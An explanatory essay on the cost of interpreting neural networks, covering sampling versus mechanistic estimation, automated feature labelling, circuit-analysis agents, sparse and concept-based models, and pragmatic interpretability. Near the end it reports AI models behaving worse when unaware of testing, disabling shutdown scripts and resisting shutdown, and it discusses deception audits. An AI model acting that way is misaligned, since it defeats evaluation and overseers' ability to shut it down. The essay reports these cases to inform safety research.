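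AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods in the first phase, which used networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons, tended to be variations on sampling. Many of these replaced random inputs with carefully spaced ones and skipped neurons that never switched on, according to *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a participant's survey of the published methods. One team's sampling-free method cut the error of third-order cumulant propagation by 77 percent, but still had about eight times the error of carefully spaced sampling on the same networks. The same team's better-scoring entry combined the two approaches by using a mechanistic estimate of the ninth layer to correct its samples, which lowered the final error by 17.6 percent.

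For the second phase, the organisers switched to 16 layers of 1,024 neurons, partly to make cumulant methods more competitive. This brought L/n back from 1/8 to 1/64, the same as in ARC's four-layer experiments, and the ranking of methods changed as the conjectured formula would suggest. *Everything we tried*, by 504aldo, reports a score of 5.4 × 10⁻⁹ for a cumulant method, more than 200 times lower than the score of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ for pure sampling. That entry ranked tenth of 139 on the public leaderboard on 10 September, and the leaders had lower errors while using even less compute. The phase closed on 17 October. The public scores are provisional because the prizes depend on a private re-run with new networks.

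By 504aldo's account, ARC's published third-order algorithm would have needed 3.7 times the budget at this size. 504aldo, a one-person team whose code the language model Claude wrote, reduced that to a quarter of the budget. Replacing a compute-intensive table of fourth-order cumulants with a multiple of the covariances roughly halved the error. The multipliers came from fitting eight public networks, and 504aldo says it is an open question why this works. The entry is therefore not purely deductive, because it relies partly on a pattern observed in particular networks.

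The first phase doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, which only requires that a good mechanistic estimator exists. But entrants had money at stake and could use any method, and the best approach they found for deep, narrow networks was to run them. Wu and colleagues list as an open problem whether mechanistic estimates can match sampling as the number of layers grows without limit, even for random networks.

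### From random networks to language models

ARC plans to begin with estimates for random networks and work out how to update them at each step of training. The furthest it has published on this plan covers networks with a single, very wide hidden layer, in which training changes only the second layer of weights. ARC doesn't expect cumulant propagation to work even there, because the high-order cumulants it drops may be the largest ones. Instead, the explanation would include tables of coefficients that describe the function the network has learned, and ARC believes an algorithm could build these tables during training. The estimator would then have to sum an infinite series based on the tables. In 2025 ARC had a brute-force way of doing this for enormous hidden layers and was still looking for an efficient way for layers that are only large.

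Wu and colleagues suggest treating the weights of a trained network as a structured part, which training selected, plus a random part. Cumulant methods might then handle the random part. Separating the two would probably require a record of training. A developer could keep this record for a new model, but it may no longer exist for an old one.

A language model also reuses the same weights for every token, and as it writes, it takes its own earlier output as input. ARC expects reused weights to make estimation much harder, even in random recurrent networks, because repeated steps can produce interesting structure by chance. Gaussian inputs have a formula that an estimator can start from, but for ordinary text a developer has only examples. A method that deduces a model's behaviour from its structure would still need some account of what people are likely to write.

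Christiano's most ambitious goals for ARC would require solving all of this. The methods would find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, work for models trained on real-world data, and answer questions that sampling cannot. He gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving these goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach fails, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

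## The view that the cost is labour, which automation makes cheaper

ARC hopes to automate explanation with new mathematics, and doesn't need anyone to read the result. Other researchers want to automate what people in the field already do by hand: look at what activates part of a model, guess what that part does, and test the guess with an experiment. They think explaining a model is expensive mainly because it takes up skilled people's time.

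Shah's estimate fits this view, since it included $2.5 million for salaries and $50 for computing. Anything that did a researcher's work for less money would lower the ratio. Counting hours also makes practical sense, because a laboratory can rent more processors within days but needs much longer to train people who can interpret a circuit. Which questions get answered therefore depends on how much time these people have, and a model may go unexplained because nobody was free to study it.

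### What slows a reader down

Even a finished explanation takes time to use. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) measured this time in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* Participants saw some facts about an alien, a list of rules that supposedly described its tastes, and a recommended meal. They had to say whether the recommendation followed from the facts and rules, which it did half the time. The researchers chose aliens so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge of what they eat. A second version replaced the meals with medicines.

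The researchers wrote the rules themselves so they could vary one thing at a time. They used lists of 2, 6 or 10 lines, with up to 2 or 5 terms in a rule's conclusion. They introduced one to five new concepts, such as "windy" for an alien who is coughing or checking the news. In some lists they defined each concept on its own line, and in others they wrote out the definition wherever the concept would have appeared. They also varied how many lines mentioned the same condition, from one to five. The table shows the average effect on response time for correct answers. It covers the 452 of 600 participants who met the researchers' standards, mainly by getting practice questions right.

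| Change to the explanation | Meals | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +3.8 s | +3.3 s |
| One more term in the conclusion | +1.3 s | +1.7 s |
| One more new concept | +8.4 s | +4.6 s |
| One more mention of the same condition | +2.4 s | +2.1 s |
| Definitions written out instead of named | −15.3 s | −11.8 s |

The effect of extra terms was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests, but the effects of extra lines and new concepts were clear. Each extra line also lowered participants' rating of the explanation by nearly 0.2 points on a ten-point scale.

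The last row surprised the researchers, who had expected a named concept to save time. Participants also rated explanations about 0.3 points higher when the definitions were written into the rules. One possible reason is that a named concept makes the reader look at a second line. The result is awkward for interpretability because a labelled dictionary of features gives the reader thousands of new concepts. But no list in the study had more than five concepts, and a definition that someone uses hundreds of times might be worth learning.

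Accuracy changed little, perhaps because people were told to put accuracy before speed. Harder explanations mostly slowed people down rather than misleading them, which supports using time as a measure of difficulty. However, the times cover only checking an explanation that someone else had supplied.

### Hours per circuit

Finding an explanation takes far longer. In March 2025, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* reported that understanding the circuits behind one response took "a few hours of human effort", even for prompts of only tens of words. The method captured only a fraction of the model's computation on those prompts. Modern models reason over thousands of words. If a 30-word prompt takes three hours and the work grows in proportion to length, a 3,000-word prompt would take 300 hours, or about two months of full-time work. Nobody knows whether the work does grow in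 proportion. It could grow faster, because later words can interact with all the earlier ones, or more slowly, because a long text may use the same circuits repeatedly.

Two months later, Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, released free software that draws such circuits for models with published weights (Anthropic, 2025). Other researchers no longer have to build the tool themselves, but they still have to work out what the drawings mean. In circuit research generally, algorithms can now find the relevant components, but people still do most of the explaining.

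A more recent figure comes from Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*. They estimate that it took about one researcher-day to analyse by hand how a small weight-sparse transformer closes quotation marks in computer code. Both this and the "few hours" are round estimates for simple behaviours. (Researchers have also timed audits that look for a hidden objective in a model, which is a narrower task than explaining how the model works.)

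### The price of a label

Automation has gone furthest with labelling, which means writing a short description of what a neuron or feature responds to. In 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons in the MLP layers of an older model, GPT-2 XL. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure. OpenAI ran 60,000 short pieces of text through GPT-2 XL, picked the five that activated each neuron most strongly, and gave them to GPT-4 with the neuron's activation at every token. GPT-4 then wrote a description. To test it, a second model used the description to predict the neuron's activations on new text.

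The prompts averaged 2,338 tokens, so labelling every neuron would take about 720 million tokens, before any testing. Lee and colleagues shortened the prompts by a factor of 1.7 to 2.6, mainly by leaving out most of the activation values. The shorter prompts produced better labels with GPT-3.5 and made no significant difference with GPT-4. But the labels were poor either way. On randomly chosen neurons, predictions based on GPT-4's labels scored about 0.12 on average, where 1 would be perfect. Because testing was also expensive, Lee and colleagues devised a less demanding substitute that compared their labels with OpenAI's.

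Prompting is only part of the work, because somebody first has to run the model on enough text to find out what activates each feature. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) instead looks at what a feature does to the model's output. One method, VocabProj, multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to score possible next tokens. A language model then summarises the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens. Another method, TokenChange, forces the feature on while the model reads 32 short random prompts, and records which tokens' scores change most.

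Describing every neuron in the MLP layers of Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model, takes an estimated 3.9 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs with the usual method, 2.8 × 10¹⁴ with VocabProj and 9.9 × 10¹³ with TokenChange. VocabProj and TokenChange therefore reduce the compute needed by factors of about 140 and 390.

The first factor holds up, but the second seems too large. The usual method records every neuron in a single pass over the text, while TokenChange has to force each neuron on separately. Gemma-2 2B has about 240,000 of these neurons, so at 1,024 tokens each, TokenChange would process about 245 million tokens, compared with 3.2 million for the usual method.

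Even the 140-fold saving is modest in absolute terms, because a processor that sustains 10¹⁴ FLOPs a second would finish the usual method in under seven minutes. The saving would matter much more with a larger sample of text. All three methods need a language model to write the descriptions, but the estimates seem to leave out its compute.

The quicker labels were also often worse. In one test, a language model read the label and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The label passed if the first five activated the feature more on average. For sparse autoencoder features from the MLP layers of GPT-2 small, 40 percent of the usual labels passed, compared with 6 percent of VocabProj's. VocabProj's labels were slightly better at describing the features' effects on the output, scoring 38 percent against 34, where guessing would score 33. Combining the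 methods generally gave the best labels, but this still requires running the text through the model.

### A million features

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando instead spent more on each label. Their system, InterpAgent, starts with an ordinary label, writes prompts that should and shouldn't activate the feature, and runs them through the model being studied. It scores the label on seven measures and revises it up to four times. With GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, InterpAgent averaged 13 model calls, 16,867 tokens, 176 seconds and $0.0061 per feature. Labelling a feature with a single call took 727 tokens and 7.4 seconds and cost about $0.0002. Based on the unrounded costs, InterpAgent was 34 times as expensive.

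The table scales these prices up to a dictionary of a million features. The last row is for a person who spends ten minutes on each feature, as assumed earlier, at Shah's $125 an hour.

| Who writes the labels | Price per feature | Price for a million |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, one call | $0.0002 | $200 |
| InterpAgent with GPT-4o mini | $0.0061 | $6,100 |
| InterpAgent with GPT-5.4 | $0.41 | $410,000 |
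| A person | $21 | $21 million |

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando give a lower price of $0.124 for GPT-5.4, a much more capable model. But the same calculation gives only $0.002 for GPT-4o mini, a third of what they measured. The table's price for GPT-5.4 is instead based on the number of tokens GPT-4o mini used and the prices they list for GPT-5.4, which are about 67 times those for GPT-4o mini.

The totals also hold only if the 26 features in the cost test were typical. They leave out the time people would spend reading the labels, and the cost of training the sparse autoencoder and running the model. At 176 seconds each, a million features would take five and a half years if processed one at a time, or about two days if processed a thousand at a time.

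The benefit of the extra $5,900 is less clear. A revised label ranked above the original for 64 percent of features with GPT-4o mini, 79 percent with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83 percent with Claude 4 Sonnet. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando take this as evidence that revision improves labels, but each original competed with up to four revised labels. With four revisions, a revised label would come first 80 percent of the time even if all five labels were equally good. The original also won more often than any single round of revision with GPT-4o mini. These win rates therefore don't show that a revised label is usually better than a first attempt, though trying five labels and keeping the best may still be worthwhile.

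### Agents that run the experiments

Labelling a feature means describing what it responds to, while analysing a circuit also requires explaining what each component does with its input. AI agents, which are language models that can run code and act on the results, have begun to analyse circuits too. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 84 small transformers whose workings were known in advance. Each transformer implements a short program, such as one that calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x.

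Their agent, HyVE, examines one component at a time. It observes the component's activity, proposes a role, and tests the proposal by changing the component and watching the output. If the test fails, it proposes another role, up to three in total. It then describes each component and infers the task of the whole circuit. Two of the models that ran HyVE, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also graded the answers, and an answer counted as correct only if both accepted it. Component descriptions scored 1 if correct and 0.5 if partly correct. The fourth column below shows the total price divided by the number of tasks described correctly.

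| Model running HyVE | Price per circuit | Tasks correct | Price per correct task | Average component score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $1.76 | 75% | $2.34 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5.4 | $0.92 | 63% | $1.46 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $0.40 | 83% | $0.48 | 0.59 |

A fourth model, Qwen3-Coder, ran on the researchers' own hardware. It took about 10 GPU-hours for all 84 circuits and described 25 percent of the tasks correctly, so each correct description took nearly half a GPU-hour.

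These prices are tiny compared with a researcher-day, which would cost $1,000 at Shah's rate. However, the average circuit had only two components, and HyVE didn't have to find them. The ranking also changed on a more realistic problem. Khan and colleagues gave the agents ten components that Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model, might use to add three numbers. Some of these looked important but had little effect on the answer. Claude described eight correctly and two partly correctly. GPT-5.4 got six right, three partly right and one wrong. Gemini, which had been the least expensive and the most accurate at identifying tasks, got one right, two partly right and seven wrong, often because it mistook a correlation with the answer for a cause. The price per correct answer on small circuits with known solutions may therefore be a poor guide to the price on a real model.

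The agents were better at proposing hypotheses than at testing them. In a sample that Khan and colleagues checked by hand, the three models in the table nearly always proposed roles that fitted their observations. GPT-5.4 also designed the best tests, but only 52 percent of its attempts to run code worked. Khan and colleagues also tried Claude Code, a general coding agent, without HyVE's fixed procedure. It identified just as many tasks on a set of 31 circuits, but a reader couldn't tell from the final answers alone which ones rested on an experiment. Claude Code changed a component to test its effect in only 15 of the 31, and in 4 it never loaded the model and inferred the task from the examples.

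Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, gave an agent the harder job of redoing six published analyses of circuits with 8 to 64 components. The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, made an average of 14.2 tool calls per component. Its explanations often matched the published ones, but overall it did no better than the same model given a fixed set of results and asked to answer immediately.

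Some of the matches may have come from the model's memory rather than the experiments. When Haklay and colleagues asked the model about one well-known circuit without giving it any data, it listed the components and their roles. When they scrambled the experimental results by increasing amounts, accuracy eventually fell sharply, so memory can't explain all the matches, but it's hard to say how well the agent would do on an unpublished circuit.

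### Paying for answers that are right

A low price per label is much less impressive if many of the labels are wrong, because the buyer doesn't know which ones to keep. The price per correct label may still be low. If a million labels cost $6,100 and 40 percent are right, the 400,000 correct ones cost about $0.015 each.

Checking whether the labels are true still takes people's time. If reading a one-line label takes 3.8 seconds, as an extra line did in the study of alien meals, reading a million of them takes about 1,050 hours. That costs $130,000 at Shah's rate, more than twenty times the cost of writing them with InterpAgent, and reading a label doesn't show whether it is true. A person could estimate the overall error rate to within about 5 percentage points by checking 400 randomly chosen labels, though this wouldn't identify the wrong labels among the rest. At ten minutes each, the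 checks would take 67 hours and cost about $8,300, still more than writing all million labels.

Language models can do some of the checking. In Khan and colleagues' study, the models' grades for component descriptions agreed well with people's. The models agreed less with people on whether an experiment tested the proposed role, and two people who judged this independently also often disagreed. Using AI to check AI also raises Filan's worry about relying on an unverified system.

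Correct labels would still leave much of the model unexplained, because they don't show how the features combine. A million features form about 500 billion pairs, and examining every pair at InterpAgent's price would cost about $3 billion. Most pairs probably never interact in any important way, so examining them all would be unnecessary, but somebody has to work out which ones matter. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) notes that most successful mechanistic explanations so far come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs. People have done little of the harder work by hand, so an agent has few examples to copy and there is no good record of how long the work would take.

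Researchers who favour automation can reasonably answer much of this by pointing out that stronger models than the ones in these studies are already available and that AI prices have been falling. Agents also keep a record of what they tried, so a person can review an experiment without repeating it. Khan and colleagues recommend using agents for now as assistants that propose roles and design tests, with failed experiments left visible to reviewers.

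Human experts aren't a perfect standard either. In one published circuit, researchers had labelled a component a "previous-token head", meaning it attends to the token just before the current one. When Haklay and colleagues checked it on 150 pieces of ordinary text, the previous token received the most attention only 42 percent of the time. They found other cases where the automated explanation was more accurate than the published one. An agent that disagrees with the experts may therefore be right, and it may be able to recheck old work that no person has time to revisit.

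The most useful improvement would be a check that needs no people. Haklay and colleagues propose one for attention heads, based on the idea that exchanging the weights of two heads with the same function should barely change the model's output. They used this to score how well different ways of grouping heads matched the model's behaviour, on a scale from −1 to 1. Across five circuits, the experts' groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21, and random ones between −0.28 and −0.18. The agent's averages ranged from −0.13 to 0.07, better than chance but usually worse than the experts. The check tests only whether the heads in a group are alike, so a group of identical heads with the wrong description would pass.

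## The view that the full cost can be avoided

Automation would reduce the effort each explanation takes, but somebody would still have to explain a trained model piece by piece. Some researchers would rather train models that take less work to explain. Others would leave most of a model unexplained and study only what a particular question requires.

### Training with most weights at zero

A transformer's layers communicate through a shared list of numbers, and each position in the list is a channel. In an ordinary (dense) transformer, every neuron can read from and write to every channel. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, OpenAI's researchers removed most of these connections by keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after each training step and setting the rest to zero. They started with a dense model and kept fewer and fewer weights over roughly the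 first half of training, until only about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections can't easily spread a concept across many channels, so the concept is more likely to get its own neuron or channel.

The researchers trained these models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they pruned the model to the smallest circuit that reached an average loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86 percent. They measured the circuit's size by counting its edges, the nonzero weights that connect its remaining parts. On average across the tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well.

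The circuit for quotation marks has nine edges. One neuron detects the opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. The main components have 41 edges, and the other 32 play no part in this task.

Another circuit detects whether a list is nested inside another list by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the text so far. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and make the model close a nested list as if it were flat. The model made this error, and so did similarly capable dense models. This result is better evidence that the researchers understood the circuit than a small edge count is, because the prediction could have been wrong.

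The hours saved by using smaller circuits are harder to estimate. The researchers spent about a day on each of three circuits, chosen because they looked simple. Without a comparable time for dense circuits, nobody can convert a 16-fold reduction in edges into hours. The bracket circuit was also less self-contained than the one for quotation marks. Its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the researchers doubted that anyone could trace the circuit without examples of the task.

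*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applies the approach to single weights. It uses two checks for whether a weight has its own explanation, and a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights passed both, far more than in dense models. The zero weights need no explanation, so this covers a large part of the model, but a person would still have to work out how the explained weights combine.

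A sparse model of this kind needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute, both to train and to run, as a dense model of similar ability. Even the low end equals the 100-fold ratio that Shah had made up for the sake of argument. Hardware is part of the reason, because an H100, a common AI processor, is about 16 times faster at multiplying solid blocks of numbers than at other arithmetic, and the sparse model's scattered zeros break up those blocks. OpenAI's researchers expect to narrow the gap but not close it, and they consider it infeasible to train a frontier model this way.

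Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much of the total cost is labour. Take Shah's image classifier, with $50 of training and $2.5 million of human work, and suppose that labour falls in proportion to circuit size. Training would then cost between $5,000 and $50,000 and understanding about $156,000, so the total would fall by more than 90 percent. For a dense model that costs $100 million to train, a sparse equivalent would cost between $10 billion and $100 billion before anyone began to explain it. (The cost ratio would improve in both cases, but partly because training had become more expensive.)

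OpenAI's researchers also tried to use sparse models to explain dense ones that already exist. They trained a sparse model alongside a four-layer dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they switched the sparse model's signal for quotation mark type from double to single and translated that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write a single mark. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These results are preliminary, and the dense model was small.

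### A layer of named concepts

The AI company Guide Labs leaves the transformer dense and adds a layer of named concepts near its output. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, first built a library of more than 33,000 concepts, including topics and tones of writing. An automatic annotator then marked which concepts appeared in each passage of the training text.

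Their concept module sits between the transformer's last layer and the step that scores possible next tokens. It rewrites the last layer's activations h as

h = k + u + ε.

Here k is a weighted sum of directions for the known concepts, which are the ones in the library. The term u is the corresponding sum for about three times as many unknown concepts, which the model learns without labels. The residual ε is what remains after k and u. The scoring step is linear, so each token's score is the sum of a known part, an unknown part and a residual part. If these are 3.0, 1.4 and 0.6, the score is 5.0, and the known and unknown concepts together account for 88 percent of it.

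This split is always exact, because ε is defined as the difference. It is informative only if ε is small and the concepts match their labels. During training, Madsen and colleagues therefore sometimes drop ε, penalise wrong predictions about which concepts a passage contains, and discourage the known and unknown parts from carrying the same information.

To measure the module's effect on loss, Madsen and colleagues trained autoregressive language models, which write one token after another, and diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens. They trained each kind with and without the module, over three orders of magnitude of compute, and fitted the curve L = aC^α to the best loss L achievable with compute C. For autoregressive models, the exponent α was −0.060 without the module and −0.070 with it. For diffusion models, it was −0.053 without and −0.072 with. Madsen and colleagues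 describe the difference as a small, fixed offset rather than a penalty that grows with scale.

A more negative exponent means that loss falls faster. Over a thousandfold increase in compute, the change from −0.060 to −0.070 lowers the loss by about an extra 7 percent, and the change for diffusion models lowers it by about an extra 12 percent. Interpretable models would eventually overtake ordinary ones if these exponents held, but Madsen and colleagues attribute the difference to the library having the same size in every model. The module makes up about 89 percent of the parameters at the 10-million-parameter scale and 4 percent at 8 billion, so the smallest interpretable models do unusually badly and the curve looks steeper than it should. The experiment is reasonable evidence that the penalty doesn't grow over the range they tested, but the exponents are little help in estimating its size.

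Steerling-8B is a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. Its predicted loss, based on the small models, was 2.61, and its actual loss was 2.72. The table shows the four interpretability metrics with two predictions, one based on compute alone and the other on model size and the amount of data separately.

| Metric | What it measures | Predicted from compute | Predicted from size and data | Steerling-8B |
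|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | Errors in predicting which known concepts a passage contains | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Concept independence loss (lower is better) | Overlap between the known and unknown parts | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | Share of a token's score that comes from known and unknown concepts | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Known concept alignment (1 to 5, higher is better) | Whether the tokens a concept promotes match its label, as graded by a language model | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

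All four metrics improved with compute in the small models. Steerling-8B's independence loss was lower than predicted from compute, but much higher than predicted by the other formula, which fitted the small models better. Madsen and colleagues' statement that the loss beat its prediction is therefore true only of the prediction from compute. More training didn't always help within a single run. In the last third of Steerling-8B's main training run, the known and unknown parts began to overlap much more, and a later stage only partly reversed this.

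Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 percent on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size averaged 57.8 percent, using roughly 2 to 16 times as much training compute. After Madsen and colleagues trained Steerling-8B to follow instructions, it averaged 33.6 percent on a different set of tests. Five comparable models averaged 45.4 percent, so the gap was wider. A model with a concept module can clearly be useful, but other developers trained the comparison models on different data, so these scores can't isolate the module's effect on performance.

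### Whether the metrics measure explanation cost

The four metrics measure the quality of a ready-made answer to one question: which concepts raised or lowered a given token's score. None of them counts hours, FLOPs or bits. The model produces an answer to that question every time it runs, so finding one takes almost no work.

Madsen and colleagues did much of that work in advance. Their annotator, a model with about 0.6 billion parameters, read 1.5 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of two FLOPs per parameter per token, this took about 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOPs, or 2.4 percent of the 7.6 × 10²² used to train Steerling-8B. The figure excludes the compute used to build the library and train the module, but it suggests a cost ratio far below one for this question.

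The question is narrow, though, because concept contribution counts unknown concepts, which nobody has named, in full. A model could score 100 percent without using any known concepts. In the final version of Steerling-8B, up to 32 known and 128 unknown concepts contribute to each token's score. Readers took 3.8 seconds per line on the alien meals task, and at that rate reading all 160 concepts would take about ten minutes per token. Most readers would look only at the top few, but many of those might have no label.

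The module also comes after the transformer, which contains about 96 percent of the parameters. If a concept such as "medical advice" is active, the module shows how it affects the next token, but not how the transformer activated it. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this and "do not claim that the entire model is human-understandable".

Even a known concept can be misunderstood, such as one labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. Someone could predict exactly how removing it would change the output and still misunderstand what the model had used. Human raters who were given words typical of a concept preferred the library's automatic label to labels written by other people, by 3.98 to 3.50 on a five-point scale. This supports the labels as descriptions of text, but is weaker evidence that the model's concepts contain nothing else.

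Steering is a more direct test, since adding a concept's direction to the activations should make the model write about that concept. After the main training run, about a third of the concepts Madsen and colleagues tried never became active at any strength. Extra training on steering raised the average score for relevance and fluency from 1.02 to 1.15 out of 2. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 1.16 before the extra training.

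### Whether interpretability has to cost performance

*Interpretability isn't Free*, an essay responding to a 2022 experiment by Anthropic, gives a reason to expect a penalty. Networks seem to use superposition because packing in extra concepts improves their predictions. Suppose 5,000 concepts would be useful to a network with 1,000 neurons. If each neuron may have only one meaning, the network must either give up 4,000 concepts and perform worse, or grow to at least five times the size. Adding neurons never fully solves the problem, because some slightly finer distinction would always improve the predictions a little. The argument is informal and assumes a fixed size and architecture. A commenter objected that interpretability might carry no penalty if clear boundaries between modules helped training escape poor solutions.

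OpenAI's results fit the essay's argument well. When the researchers kept the total number of parameters fixed and made the weights sparser, circuits shrank but predictions got worse. They had to use a larger model to get both smaller circuits and better predictions.

The results from Guide Labs don't contradict it either. The module adds parameters, and the transformer in front of it can use as much superposition as before. Madsen and colleagues tried removing ε to force every prediction through the concepts, but the model lost so much capability that they restored ε. Their experiments do show that the penalty need not grow with scale, at least for the range of compute they tested and for this limited kind of interpretability.

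But the module's share of the parameters shrinks only because the library stays the same size. If larger models keep drawing finer distinctions, as the essay predicts, 33,000 labels will cover less and less of what the models represent. The rest would have to go into unknown concepts or the residual. Anthropic's researchers suspected a similar effect in their 2022 experiment, where changing the network made some features easier to read but probably made others harder to find. The essay quotes the writer Gwern's warning that such methods could produce a network that looks simple on the surface but does its real computation elsewhere.

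### Explaining only what the question needs

Neel Nanda's mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and was disappointed. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team said it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It also saw no sign that interpretable-by-design models would become cheap enough to use at the frontier. Guide Labs had not yet published its results at that point. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, reports that Nanda considers the most ambitious version of the field probably dead.

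The team now starts from a safety problem and looks for a task that would show progress on it. Researchers try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and turn to more elaborate ones only if those fail. When they explore without a task in mind, they aim to stop after about two weeks and look for one. They therefore limit their effort in advance and then see how much they can understand within that limit.

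The team's main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, largely because it had become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers took the difference in the model's activations between two contrasting prompts and used it as a steering vector, which they could add or subtract while the model ran. When they used it to partly suppress the model's awareness of being tested, the model misbehaved about 8 percent of the time. Sparse autoencoders, which had taken the field far more effort, did no better. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) uses the same case to argue against making complete understanding the goal.

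In another case, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The DeepMind team read the model's reasoning and traced the behaviour to confusion over two conflicting instructions. Once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. This answered the team's question with very little work and without examining any weights or activations, though it isn't a mechanistic explanation.

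Such answers can be unreliable. The vector that suppressed awareness of testing might also have contained concepts related to misbehaviour and caused some of the 8 percent. The DeepMind team doubts this but recognises that researchers have to check. The research group Palisade found that even with the clarified prompt, some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown.

The DeepMind team suspects that networks have an understandable structure that drives their main behaviour, plus a long tail of messy heuristics that also matter for performance. If so, most of the work of a full explanation would go into the heuristics, and researchers could avoid it by ignoring them or putting a limit on their effects. This works only if the heuristics don't matter for the question at hand, which is more plausible for a model's usual behaviour than for rare failures.

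In an online discussion, researchers roughly estimated how much explanation could be avoided. One participant expected the full manual for a 10-terabyte model to be about as long as the model, or 10 million copies of *Moby-Dick*, though human concepts might shorten it to 100,000 copies. Another replied that an audit for deception might only have to identify the deception circuits and detect when they are active, which could mean explaining 0.0001 percent of the network. That explanation would take 10 megabytes, or ten copies of *Moby-Dick*, and the same reduction from human concepts would shorten it to about a tenth of a copy. The same person thought that methods meant to survive further training might require understanding more than 99.99 percent of the network.

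Nobody measured these percentages. They also describe the length of the explanation, not the work of finding it. Someone who needs only a millionth of a network still has to locate that millionth. OpenAI's researchers suggest training a bridged sparse model only on a narrow set of inputs, such as those involving deception, refusal or goal-seeking. This should take less compute than covering everything the dense model does, but they haven't tried it on a frontier model.

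### The car and the engine

Lucius Bushnaq, who worked on the parameter decompositions described earlier, objects to treating the length of a complete description as the central problem. In an online exchange, he compared a network to a Toyota Corolla. For now, he wants a basic understanding of combustion engines rather than an account of every plate and cable, and he isn't much concerned with how to trade a blueprint's length against its accuracy.

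A commenter replied to Bushnaq that an explanation should shorten the full record of the network's calculations on every piece of training data, rather than the list of weights. With a billion tokens of training data, that record would be about a billion times as long as the list of weights. The commenter based this view on compact proofs.

On this view, a complete parts list can still explain very little. The commenter imagined a 17th-century scholar who knows that a small gap between two pieces of metal can produce a spark and that petrol burns and expands. A frame-by-frame description of a car's motion would eventually convince the scholar that the car could move, but it would still be difficult for one person to hold the whole explanation in mind. Similarly, people already know the building blocks of a neural network, which are additions and multiplications.

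The two positions overlap. The principle of the combustion engine is valuable partly because it replaces many frames with one short account, which is what the commenter means by compression. But the commenter's measure scores an explanation of one network on a given set of data, while understanding combustion also helps someone make sense of other cars. Filan had hoped that understanding would carry over in this way when he argued that the first classifier would be the hardest to explain. Bushnaq's analogy doesn't establish that networks have such principles, or that knowing them would reveal whether a particular model is dangerous without inspecting that model.

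### Choosing the part in advance

A researcher who wants to explain only the part that matters has to know which part that is. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one critic argued that it is nearly impossible to say beforehand how the most important scientific breakthroughs will be useful. Before Newton and Darwin had their theories, they could hardly have predicted what those theories would change. The critic worried that researchers who must justify each project by its expected benefits will miss such discoveries.

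The same difficulty arises inside a network. An audit that explains the deception circuits works only if deception has circuits of its own. A model might instead deceive people with the same parts it uses to plan and write persuasively, and the audit could then find nothing suspicious. Anthropic's researchers had a reason to look because misbehaviour had unexpectedly dropped to zero, but a less conspicuous problem might not have given them one.

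Another commenter answered that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work, and that many people think such work can substantially reduce the risks from AI. The DeepMind team concedes that undirected research may produce the most important insights and wants some of the field to continue it, but thinks researchers already do too much of it relative to its value because they enjoy it. The team's reply is sensible as advice on dividing researchers' time, but it doesn't help an auditor who can read only a millionth of a network decide which part to read.

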